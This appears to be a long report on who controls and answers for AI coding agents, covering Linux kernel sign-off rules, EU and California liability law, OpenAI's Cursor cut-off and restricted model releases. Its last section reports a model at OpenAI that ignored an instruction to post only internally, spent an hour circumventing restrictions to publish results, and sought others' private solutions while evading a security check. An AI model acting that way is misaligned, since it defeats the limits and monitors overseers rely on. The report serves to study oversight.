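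The reply is convincing for a company that really does this, but a second person can approve the settings without properly checking them, as can happen with a pull request. The reviewer has to know where the settings fall short. For example, OpenAI's documentation warns that a rule against reading certain files doesn't cover every program on Windows. In a review of 142 studies, Jha and colleagues found that most proposed defences still rely on a model's judgement, and they call for research on limits that a system can enforce.

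The toolmaker keeps some authority too, because it decides what happens by default when a control fails. If Auto-review breaks down, the action it was checking doesn't run. But according to OpenAI, if Codex has no valid saved copy of the central requirements and can't fetch them, it runs without them. The shop can guard against this by installing the same limits on each computer. At OpenAI, the same company builds the tool and writes the limits its engineers work under. OpenAI doesn't say who in the company may change those limits or whether a second person has to agree.

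## Who answers for the code: the Linux kernel's sign-off rule and the law

The people who set an agent's limits may do so without consulting the person who accepts its code, and may never see that code themselves. Somebody still has to answer for any harm the code does. The Linux kernel project deals with this by requiring a named person to sign for every change.

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs most of the world's servers, every Android phone and many household devices. Contributors submit changes, called patches, mostly by email. Maintainers, who each look after part of the code, accept or reject them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, has the final say.

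### What a sign-off certifies

Each patch carries a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives a person's name and email address. Torvalds introduced it in 2004, after a company called SCO claimed that Linux contained code it owned. By adding the line, a contributor agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement printed in Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*. She certifies that one of three things is true:

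- She wrote the patch, at least in part, and has the right to submit it under the file's open-source licence.
- She based it on earlier work whose licence allows her to submit it.
- Somebody who certified one of these things gave it to her, and she has not changed it.

The developer also accepts that the project will keep a public record of her contribution indefinitely. The project takes no anonymous contributions, and maintainers who pass a patch along add their own sign-off lines, so anyone can trace the patch's route into the kernel.

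The Linux kernel documentation page *AI Coding Assistants*, as it stood on 5 November 2026, forbids AI agents to add the sign-off line because "only humans can legally certify" the statement. An agent can't hold a copyright, and nobody can take it to court for a false declaration. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing rules, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. The page also requires AI assistants that look for bugs to try to reproduce each one, write and test a fix, and state plainly what they could not test. It forbids them to send anything themselves.

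The certificate covers where code came from, not whether it works, so a contributor could truthfully sign a patch she does not understand. A separate document, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, tells contributors to submit only what they understand and can defend. Maintainers may reject anything else without a detailed review.

AI also makes the origin of code harder to certify. A programmer who copies a function from a website knows where she found it, but if a model gives her the same function, she usually can't check whether it closely follows licensed code in the training data, so part of what she certifies is a guess.

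### A label that few people used

Until autumn 2026, the kernel project also required contributors to label AI help. Under the rules that Torvalds merged in February, a patch written with an AI tool needed an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the model version. In a mailing-list message of 1 July 2026, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. The project could find the affected code if a court ruled against a model over copyright, or if a model turned out to produce a certain kind of security flaw more often. He would not predict whether either use would ever prove worthwhile.

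Other developers objected that the line gave AI companies free advertising, so the maintainers shortened it that summer to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). Corbet proposed the change in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026) and mentioned there that at least one maintainer was already removing the labels before accepting patches. It was also unclear how much help required a label. Someone in the July discussion asked whether it applied to a contributor who had used a model only to explore designs and then written the patch by hand.

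The label did have defenders, one of whom wrote in another July message that they did not care about statistics but used the information to decide how to review a patch. But most people left the label out. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports, citing the news site LWN, that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle, about 10%, carried it. One maintainer guessed that nine in ten contributors used such models. Some had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash.

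The maintainers agreed to drop the label at their annual summit in Prague on 8 October. Sasha Levin, an Nvidia engineer, proposed the new wording the next day, and by 5 November the label was gone from the page on AI assistants. Contributors are still expected to disclose their use of tools, but in a looser form. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*, the proposal left the guidelines on tool-generated content unchanged. Under these, contributors should describe in the covering message or change description which tools they used, on which parts, and how they tested the result. If a short series of prompts produced most of the code, they should include the prompts.

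Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, opposed removing the label without a replacement. He argued that a rule makes the project's expectations clear even if some people ignore it, and he worried that contributors would now resist when a maintainer asked about AI. Torvalds replied that by the same logic the project should ban compilers, and wrote, "I expect people to understand what they are doing."

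Torvalds is right that a programmer's choice of tool is little evidence of their competence. But Pinchart's point still holds despite the joke about compilers, because a compiler translates what the programmer wrote, whereas a model can supply the whole idea. A reviewer who knows this can ask different questions.

### Why NetBSD bans AI-written code

NetBSD, a smaller open-source operating system, took the opposite approach in 2024. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) says it banished anything tainted by AI. "Tainted" is NetBSD's own term for code whose licensing is in doubt. Its developer guidelines presume that code from a large language model is tainted, and nobody may add such code without written approval from the project's core team.

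NetBSD's reason is mainly legal. It publishes its code under a permissive licence that lets companies build it into closed products. If a model reproduced code from a project with stricter terms, NetBSD would be passing on rights it never had. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) lists poor quality alongside copyright and licensing among other projects' reasons.

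NetBSD's rule is no easier to enforce than the kernel's label, because contributors can hide their use of AI from either project. The rule does spare honest contributors from having to certify an origin they can't check, but it also means NetBSD turns away good repairs along with bad ones. Losing those repairs may do more harm to a project with few developers than it would to Linux.

### What a name can't prove

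The kernel's rule makes a person responsible for every patch. If a patch breaks something, the maintainers know whom to ask, and contributors who sign careless work risk their reputation with the people who decide on their next patch. This matters a lot in a project whose members mostly know each other by email.

The sign-off looks the same whether the contributor studied the patch for a week or glanced at it. Asking the contributor to explain how the code works is a better test, and the guidelines expressly allow maintainers to do so, but it takes time. The record cycle of 18,533 changes included nearly 800 first-time contributors. Torvalds suggested giving low priority to patches from people who know neither the kernel nor how to use the tools.

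Even an expert can "understand" code in several ways. LinuxStans reports that Torvalds used an AI tool on a bug in code too obscure for him to follow. A test program then confirmed the bug and turned up three more, all from 2013. His understanding of that code came partly from the model, but the test program gave him independent evidence. A contributor who relies only on the model's explanation has much less evidence, and her sign-off would not show that.

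A sign-off may also put the blame on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this risk in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, Elish argued, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the system and the companies behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve was stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed because a light showed that the control system had ordered it to close. Much of the blame fell on them, although engineers had designed the light to show the order rather than the valve's position.

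An unpaid kernel contributor fits this description only loosely. She chose to use the model, nobody set her a deadline, and she can hold the patch back until she understands it. An employee often can't hold it back, especially if she has been ordered to double her output, like the engineers at the company He and colleagues followed. If such a company adopted the kernel's wording, "full responsibility" would fall on people who did not choose the target, the tool or how long they had to read the code.

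"Full responsibility" in the kernel also has little to do with paying for damage. Linux's licence disclaims all warranties and, as far as the law allows, all liability for damage. A manufacturer that builds Linux into a household product can't apply that disclaimer to a customer the product injures, so the law determines who pays for the injury.

### When the EU's AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act has the most direct legal rules on human control. It divides its strictest requirements, which cover "high-risk" AI systems, between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name, while the deployer uses it at work.

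Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as the risks require, the person overseeing it must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. The provider must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

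Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in it. The organisation must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if a serious risk appears, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These conditions come close to what the reviewer of a payment fix needs. However, Article 26 sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee in a day, so a company could appoint a qualified person and then give her more decisions than she can properly review.

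Neither article applies to most coding agents, because writing software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Classification under the Act depends on a system's purpose, so whether the articles apply to a particular agent depends on what it is used for.

| Situation | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| An agent writes ordinary control software for a door lock | Neither is high-risk. Software that follows fixed rules does not become an AI system because an AI wrote it |
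| An agent helps to build an AI system that ranks job applicants | The ranking system is high-risk, whoever wrote its code. The agent is not |
| An employer uses AI to score its programmers from their agents' logs | The scoring system is high-risk, because it evaluates workers |
| A utility lets an agent run safety controls for a water supply | Probably high-risk. If the vendor never intended this use, the utility may take on the provider's duties |

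AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives companies more time to prepare for the Act's high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act has separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models.

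Authorities can fine a company that breaks these rules, but the Act gives an injured person no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. Anyone harmed by an agent's code therefore has to rely on more general law.

### A door lock that opens itself

Suppose a European company sells a smart door lock that runs on Linux. In spring 2028 a coding agent writes an update to save battery power. Because of a mistake in the update, the bolt stays open after a restart while the phone app shows it as closed. An engineer approves the pull request on a busy afternoon, and that night the company sends the update to 40,000 homes. A burglar finds one of the doors unlocked, goes in, injures the owner, smashes a cabinet and steals her jewellery.

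Her best claim is under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. So she can't use it against the volunteers who wrote the lock's copy of Linux, but a manufacturer that builds Linux into the lock is liable for defects in that code.

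The owner has to prove that the lock was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove that anybody was careless, so her claim doesn't depend on how much of the code the engineer read, and the company can't defend itself by showing that a person approved the update.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also take into account any failure of a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, and a lock is a clear example. The company can't defend itself by saying that the lock worked on the day it was sold, because the directive makes manufacturers liable for defects in updates under their control. It also can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the burglar.

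She may need the company's records to show what happened. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. This could include test results, the engineer's approval and the agent's logs. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the lock was defective, though the company can try to prove otherwise. The same presumption applies if the lock obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A company that kept no logs will find it harder to rebut the presumption.

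The owner can claim for her injuries and the broken cabinet. Her claim for the jewellery is less certain, because the directive covers "damage to, or destruction of" property and the stolen jewellery is presumably undamaged. Until a court decides this, she may have to claim for the jewellery under national law or from her insurer.

EU countries had to have national laws implementing the directive in place by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, the owner can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. She has to use existing national law, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

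Owners of identical locks could also have quite different claims, depending on when the locks were sold. A lock sold in 2025 still falls under the older directive of 1985, which lets a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. That defence fits a faulty update issued three years later rather well. The owner could argue that the update was a new product, or that it changed the lock so much that the newer rules apply, but neither argument is sure to succeed.

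### Duties to report and repair

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of products that connect to other devices or networks. Its main duties apply to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027. The Act lists smart door locks among the "important" products that need stricter checks before sale. A lock's manufacturer must assess its security risks and take care when choosing outside components such as Linux. The manufacturer must also fix vulnerabilities without delay, test the lock regularly and provide free security updates for a support period of normally at least five years.

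The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover older locks. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or learns of a severe incident affecting the product's security, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. It must also inform the affected users.

The faulty update might not count as an exploited vulnerability, because trying a door handle is not really a cyberattack. It is probably a severe incident, since the lock has lost its most important function. The company would then have to warn the authorities and its customers quickly, which matters more to the other 39,999 households than a lawsuit. It would have to do this even if it did not yet know whether the agent, the engineer or the test system was at fault.

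Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the central duties. The fine doesn't go to the burgled owner. But if the company broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, she can use the breach in her own case to establish another presumption that the lock was defective.

The duties rest on the manufacturer, regardless of how it wrote the update. Volunteers who contribute code to someone else's product do not have these duties. The Act is therefore clearer than the kernel's rule about who should be responsible, and it places responsibility on the business that chose the components and sold the product.

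### California's answer to "the AI did it"

Suppose the company also sold the lock in California, and a burglar entered a house in Sacramento the same night. The owner can sue the manufacturer for selling a defective product, and for negligence if it failed to take reasonable care, for example by sending an untested update to every lock at once.

A state law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Neither the lock company nor the agent's vendor can therefore escape liability on the grounds that the agent wrote the fault by itself.

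The law creates no new right to compensation, though, and it leaves other defences available. The company may still argue that the update did not cause the burglary, that somebody else shares the blame, or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. In a negligence case, the last argument can come close to the forbidden one, because "nobody could have predicted what the agent would do" differs from "the agent acted on its own" mainly in wording. Courts will have to decide how much of the forbidden defence to allow in this form. The foreseeability argument should not help the lock company much, because anyone who releases an update for a lock can foresee that a door left open may lead to a burglary.

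California also treats the burglar's part differently. A jury can assign him a share of the responsibility for the owner's pain and suffering, and a merely negligent company doesn't have to pay that share. Burglars seldom have much money, so she may never collect that share.

### Where contracts decide who pays

The lock company can't use its terms of sale to exclude or limit an injured person's rights under the EU directive. In the United States, the app's terms may require the owner to use private arbitration instead of going to court. Contracts matter more in claims against parties other than the lock company and in claims brought by businesses.

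| Claim | In the EU | In California | Role of contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner against the agent's vendor | She would have to show that the agent was itself a defective product and caused her damage. The argument is untested | AB 316 rules out the autonomy defence, but she still needs a legal basis, and courts have not settled when software alone is a product | Small, since she has no contract with the vendor |
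| Owner against the engineer | The directive covers businesses, not their employees. A claim would depend on national law on fault | She could allege negligence, but the employer answers for its staff's work and must normally cover their losses | Small |
| Dentist whose practice used the same lock, for stolen equipment | The directive does not cover property used only for work | Possible for a defective product, and under the sales contract | Often large |
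| Lock company against the agent's vendor | Mainly a contract claim | Mainly a contract claim | Usually decisive |

The vendor's position would change if its model were built into the lock, for instance to recognise the owner's voice. The model would then be a component of the lock, and if a defect in the model had made the lock defective, the owner could claim under the EU directive against the vendor as well as the lock's manufacturer. A tool that only helped to write the software has a much less direct connection to the accident.

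Vendors of AI tools commonly make the customer responsible for checking the output and cap their own liability at about a year's fees. Suppose the lock company paid the vendor €50,000 over the past year and then spends €3 million on compensation and repairs. Under that cap, it could recover less than 2% of its loss, even if it proved that the agent had ignored an explicit instruction. Courts in some countries, including Germany, can strike out unreasonable standard terms between businesses, but a small manufacturer would be unwise to count on that. It can try to negotiate a higher cap, access to logs after an accident, and notice before the vendor changes the model.

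The engineer is unlikely to pay the owner anything under either system. In that respect the law protects her better than a rule that puts full responsibility on whoever signs. But product liability law doesn't stop the company from dismissing her or telling the press that she failed to follow procedure.

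## Who may use the models: the Cursor cut-off and restricted releases

A contract can require a vendor to give notice before it withdraws a model, but the customer still loses the model when the notice period ends. In August 2026 OpenAI gave the coding tool Cursor 76 days' notice, and every developer who used OpenAI's models through Cursor had to plan around the cut-off date.

Cursor became popular partly because it let developers choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (The Indian Express, 2026). *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026) reports that SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor's parent company with its newly listed shares. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, in February. When the purchase closed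 on 14 August, a tool known for its neutrality came to belong to a company with its own models.

### OpenAI gives notice

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August, proposed to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. Until then, Cursor would keep its existing OpenAI models but get no new ones, including Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI said the notice period was the longest its contract allowed. The contract also gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after the acquisition, so it could have lost the right to cancel if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved.

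OpenAI's main reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, and it gave two examples from Musk's companies. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, a practice called distillation.

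The second example is stronger because Musk confirmed it himself and it is directly relevant to Cursor. A coding tool handles many answers from the models it offers, and an owner that trains a rival model could use those answers to train it. But OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of anything, and OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be wary, since Codex competes with Cursor.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that he was trying to resolve the matter. He said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". Anthropic promised to keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor.

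The 5% loss was probably small for Cursor, but the average doesn't show how much individual customers lost. If Cursor had 1,000 customers of equal size, the average would be about 5% whether each used OpenAI for 5% of its work or 55 used it for 90% and the rest not at all.

### What a customer's own key could replace

OpenAI's help page listed three ways developers would still have been able to use its models inside Cursor. Cursor's *Bring your own API key* sets further conditions on some of them. An API key is a code that identifies a customer to a model's supplier, which then bills that customer directly.

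| Route | What would keep working | What the customer would lose |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own OpenAI key | Chat and agent work on the developer's own computer | Autocomplete, agents running in the cloud, automations and Cursor's command-line program |
| OpenAI's Codex extension | Codex, as a separate agent inside the Cursor window | OpenAI models in Cursor's own features |
| An account with a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Azure | Local chat and agent work with the models set up in that account | The same features as with an OpenAI key, and perhaps some of the model's settings |

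The first route was narrower than OpenAI's page suggested. As of late November, Cursor accepted customers' OpenAI keys only for standard models that do not reason before answering. That presumably excluded GPT-6.2 Sol, one of OpenAI's newer models, because users can't turn off its reasoning.

Using a key also changed who was responsible for the customer's code. Cursor's promise that nobody would retain the data did not cover requests made with a customer's own key. Those requests came under the supplier's privacy policy but still passed through Cursor's servers, so the customer depended on both companies' terms.

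Suppose the shop's developers had used an OpenAI model in Cursor to repair the payment page. With their own API key, they could have kept asking an agent for edits at their desks after the cut-off. But the agent that checks the payment code every night in Cursor's cloud would have needed another model, and someone would have had to check whether that model caught the same faults.

### What happened on 12 November

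The cut-off never took effect. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access and, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, set no new date. SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build" at the end of the month. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.

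OpenAI credited technical progress by the two companies and said that the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic notes that outsiders cannot tell what the protections are or how they would prevent another dispute. It also repeats two unconfirmed guesses by the news site TechCrunch, that OpenAI wants more revenue before it sells shares to the public and that SpaceX wants to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

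In August OpenAI had explained the decision by citing trust and its new accountability for how people used Astra. The new protections may have met that concern, or the two companies may have agreed on a price. Developers cannot tell which, and they had no part in either decision.

The threat had effects even though OpenAI never carried it out. Cursor did not offer Astra until about three months after OpenAI began releasing it. Companies that used OpenAI's models through Cursor had to spend the autumn either moving their work or relying on the two sides to settle. Those that moved lost some time, but they had no good reason in September to expect a settlement.

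### Two cut-offs in 2025

Anthropic had done much the same a year earlier. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said he had received less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase then fell through, and Windsurf regained Claude after another company, Cognition, bought it.

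That August Anthropic also revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. It said OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tools in breach of its terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

Kaplan's reason is easy to understand, since few companies want to supply a competitor. But the leading developers all sell their own coding agents, so almost any successful coding tool competes with its suppliers. The tool's customers can therefore lose access to a model over a dispute unrelated to how they use it.

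### Models for selected users

Cursor's access to models was at risk because of who owned the company. Developers also hold back models because of what the models can do. In a restricted release, a developer makes a model, or its strongest functions, available only to users it selects.

Anthropic restricted access to a whole model in April 2026. It did not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a group of large organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty others that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers exploited them. Anthropic chose the participants, mainly by how much other people depend on their software.

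Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, support Anthropic's caution. The institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first exploration to full control. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of ten attempts, and later in six of ten. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. Nobody was defending the network, so the tests do not show that the model could break into a well-guarded bank. They do show that it could sometimes complete a long attack, which matters because an attacker who can easily try again needs to succeed only once.

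OpenAI restricted functions rather than the model. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety rules. Under the 2025 version of those rules, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Two days later, OpenAI began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and other customers were due to get it within days.

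The version of Astra on general sale refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Only a small group of testers was to have the full abilities at first, though OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. An ordinary customer can ask Astra to repair the payment page, but it may refuse to prove that an attacker could break in. The version that Grok Build now sells is not necessarily the one the testers have.

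### Who should choose

The best argument for restriction is that fixes take time. A model that finds a flaw in widely used server software gives attackers and defenders the same information, but attackers can use it at once, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and persuade thousands of companies to install it.

Suppose the repair takes two weeks to write, and companies then install it at a steady rate over the next six. If everyone has the model from the start, some companies remain exposed to attackers for up to eight weeks. If attackers get a comparable model four months later, the last company will have installed the repair about nine weeks earlier. If they get one after one month, only about a third of the companies will have installed it by then. Restricting the model therefore helps a good deal when the head start is long and the defenders use it.

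Anthropic and OpenAI both act on this argument, which applies much better to shared software than to code that only one company uses. When a Glasswing participant repairs Linux, the shop benefits because its servers run on Linux. But no participant will check the shop's own payment page, and the shop can't use the model to check it itself.

The best argument against restriction is that it lets a company decide which banks, hospitals and governments get the strongest tool for finding flaws, a power over their security that people normally expect a public authority to hold. The company will tend to know large American technology companies better than a hospital group in Portugal, and it sells other products to many of the organisations it is judging. Even if its choices are sensible, the least prepared organisations could get access last.

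Truell's complaint about "neutral infrastructure" is a commercial version of this objection. A business that has to build on a model wants the supplier to treat customers alike, as an electricity company does. OpenAI would presumably answer that its customers, unlike an electricity company's, could use what it sells to build a rival product or break into other people's systems.

Each side is right about a different part of the decision. The developer knows most about what its model can do, so it is well placed to judge whether some functions are too dangerous for general sale. But that knowledge gives it no advantage in deciding whether a hospital should get access before a bank. A developer could publish its criteria, give reasons when it refuses an applicant and let someone outside the company review the refusal, without releasing the model more widely. Limiting particular functions, as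 OpenAI did, leaves fewer people dependent on the developer's judgement than withholding the whole model, but it works only if the safeguards on the public version hold.

Whether such a head start could let a few people seize power is a separate and larger question.

### What limits a supplier's power

Rival models are the most obvious limit on a developer's power to cut off customers. Anthropic's promise to Cursor showed that a customer who loses one supplier may find another eager to help. But a rival can have its own reasons to leave, and the Indian Express reports that the SpaceX purchase had raised fears that both OpenAI and Anthropic would withdraw. Rivals are also little help to a company that wants a restricted function if every leading developer restricts it.

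Notice periods give customers time to use those alternatives. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). After the shutdown date, requests for the old model return an error because OpenAI does not redirect them to a newer one. Versions that customers have trained further stop working on the same day.

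Retiring a model can raise customers' costs even when the supplier announces it well in advance. Suppliers charge by the token, a short piece of text. A company that sends GPT-5 mini 100 million tokens a month and gets 10 million back pays $45. The same volume costs $150 with GPT-6.1 Terra, the replacement OpenAI recommends. A smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, would cost $15, but the company first has to test whether it does the job well enough.

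The law adds little protection beyond these notice periods. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, notes that Europe's cloud switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops supplying them.

Tools that work with several models make it easier to switch between them. Cursor's users could have switched models with a few clicks for much of their work. But they also depend on the tool's supplier, and people who chose Cursor to avoid depending on one model developer found in August that a model developer owned it. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that a company's prompts, project rules and tests should keep working if either the model or the tool disappears. The company should therefore store them in its own files, not in a vendor's settings.

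Open-weight models are the hardest for a supplier to take away, because their developers publish the trained model and anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. People can keep using their copies even if the developer later changes its policy or is sold. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that these models were about four months behind the best ones. A model that far behind is usually good enough to repair a payment page, though the shop would have to run it or pay someone to do so.

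That lag also limits what restriction can achieve. If open-weight models follow about four months behind in hacking as well as in general ability, a developer that withholds a dangerous function gains roughly the head start in the example above. Once an open-weight model catches up, nobody can choose who uses it or withdraw it if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected. A short lag therefore gives less reason to worry that one company will control a capability for long, but it also gives defenders less time to prepare. The four-month estimate is for general ability and may not hold for hacking, so the head start could be longer or shorter.

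### Five per cent and ninety per cent

The harm from a cut-off depends on how much work a company has to move and how long it has to move it. Suppose two companies each have 40 regular jobs for agents, such as updating software packages or repairing failed tests. The first uses models from a supplier that is about to withdraw for two of its jobs (5%), and the second uses them for 36 (90%). If one engineer needs two working days to move a job to another model, adjust the instructions and check the results, the first company needs four days of work and the second needs 72.

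| Notice | Working days available | Jobs moved in time, company with 5% | Jobs moved in time, company with 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under five days, as at Windsurf | About 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 36 |
| 76 days, as at Cursor | About 53 | 2 of 2 | 26 of 36 |
| Six months, as for GPT-5 | About 130 | 2 of 2 | 36 of 36 |

With 76 days' notice, the second company can assign a second engineer, and the two would finish in time, after 36 working days. With under five days' notice, a second engineer wouldn't be enough, and nearly nine tenths of the company's agent work would stop on the day of the cut-off. People could then do some of that work by hand, if enough of them still know how.

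A temporary loss is harder to plan for. Customers went without Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days after its launch in June 2026. If a similar interruption came without warning, the second company's engineer would move about six jobs before the old model came back, leaving the other 30 idle. She wouldn't know on the first day whether to start moving jobs or wait.

The share of work is only a rough guide to the damage. If one of the first company's two jobs is the nightly check for double charges, losing it for a week could do more harm than losing thirty jobs that tidy up old code. A company can find out how exposed it is by switching off its main supplier for a day and watching which jobs fail. It can also send a tenth of its work to a second supplier all year round, so that its engineers have already adjusted the instructions for another model when they need it.

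Neither precaution gives the company any say in what its suppliers do. SpaceX could negotiate for three months because it owned a popular tool and had a lot of computing power to rent out. The shop would have received an email giving the cut-off date, with no chance to negotiate.

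## Agents inside the laboratories: who can see them and stop them

The staff of a frontier developer often work with a new model for weeks or months before customers can buy it. During this internal deployment, the company's strongest models work on its own code, including the code it uses to train and test later models. Once a model is on sale, thousands of customers can notice when it misbehaves and share what they find. Before then, few people outside the company can see what its agents do, and they have no way to stop a run.

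OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, when OpenAI trains and tests the model in closed environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, when other people and organisations do. OpenAI's best-documented failures of 2026 happened in the first two stages.

### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. It also reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, compared with less than 1% in February, and that about 30,000 agents run at a time on a single platform.

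The 80% figure refers to code that Anthropic accepted, regardless of who had the idea or how closely anyone read it. "Leads" is a level on Anthropic's own scale of automation, and people still supervise the work at that level. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much supervision this involves in practice.

Anthropic made the measurements itself and used its own models for some of the ratings. It sells Claude, so it benefits from high figures, and these would be higher still if its models overrate the work of similar models. But Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, and a company trying to impress investors would not invent that result. Claude can apparently lead a quarter of the research without doubling the company's pace, perhaps because people still have to decide which results matter.

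The 30,000 agents matter most for oversight. Checking each one for five minutes a day would take 2,500 hours, the full-time work of more than 300 people. Anthropic's staff can't be watching most of these agents directly. They must rely on samples, summaries and automated monitors, so their control depends on whether the monitors cover the right work and whether anyone acts on an alert. OpenAI's record in 2026 is a good test of both.

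### A model that OpenAI paused and brought back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the company's experience with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI reports that a limited group used it inside the company under monitoring, and that the model did several things the company's existing tests had not predicted.

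In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat. Instead, it followed the contest's instructions to submit results as a public pull request, and spent an hour getting around the restrictions that blocked it from doing so. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

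In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on, and told the user that it was avoiding a security check. OpenAI concluded that each step of a long task can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. Permission prompts, and any automated approver that considers one action at a time, can miss this.

OpenAI's staff noticed the behaviour, and the company paused internal access. It has not published when the behaviour began or how soon the pause followed. Before restoring limited access, it turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether the model should continue.

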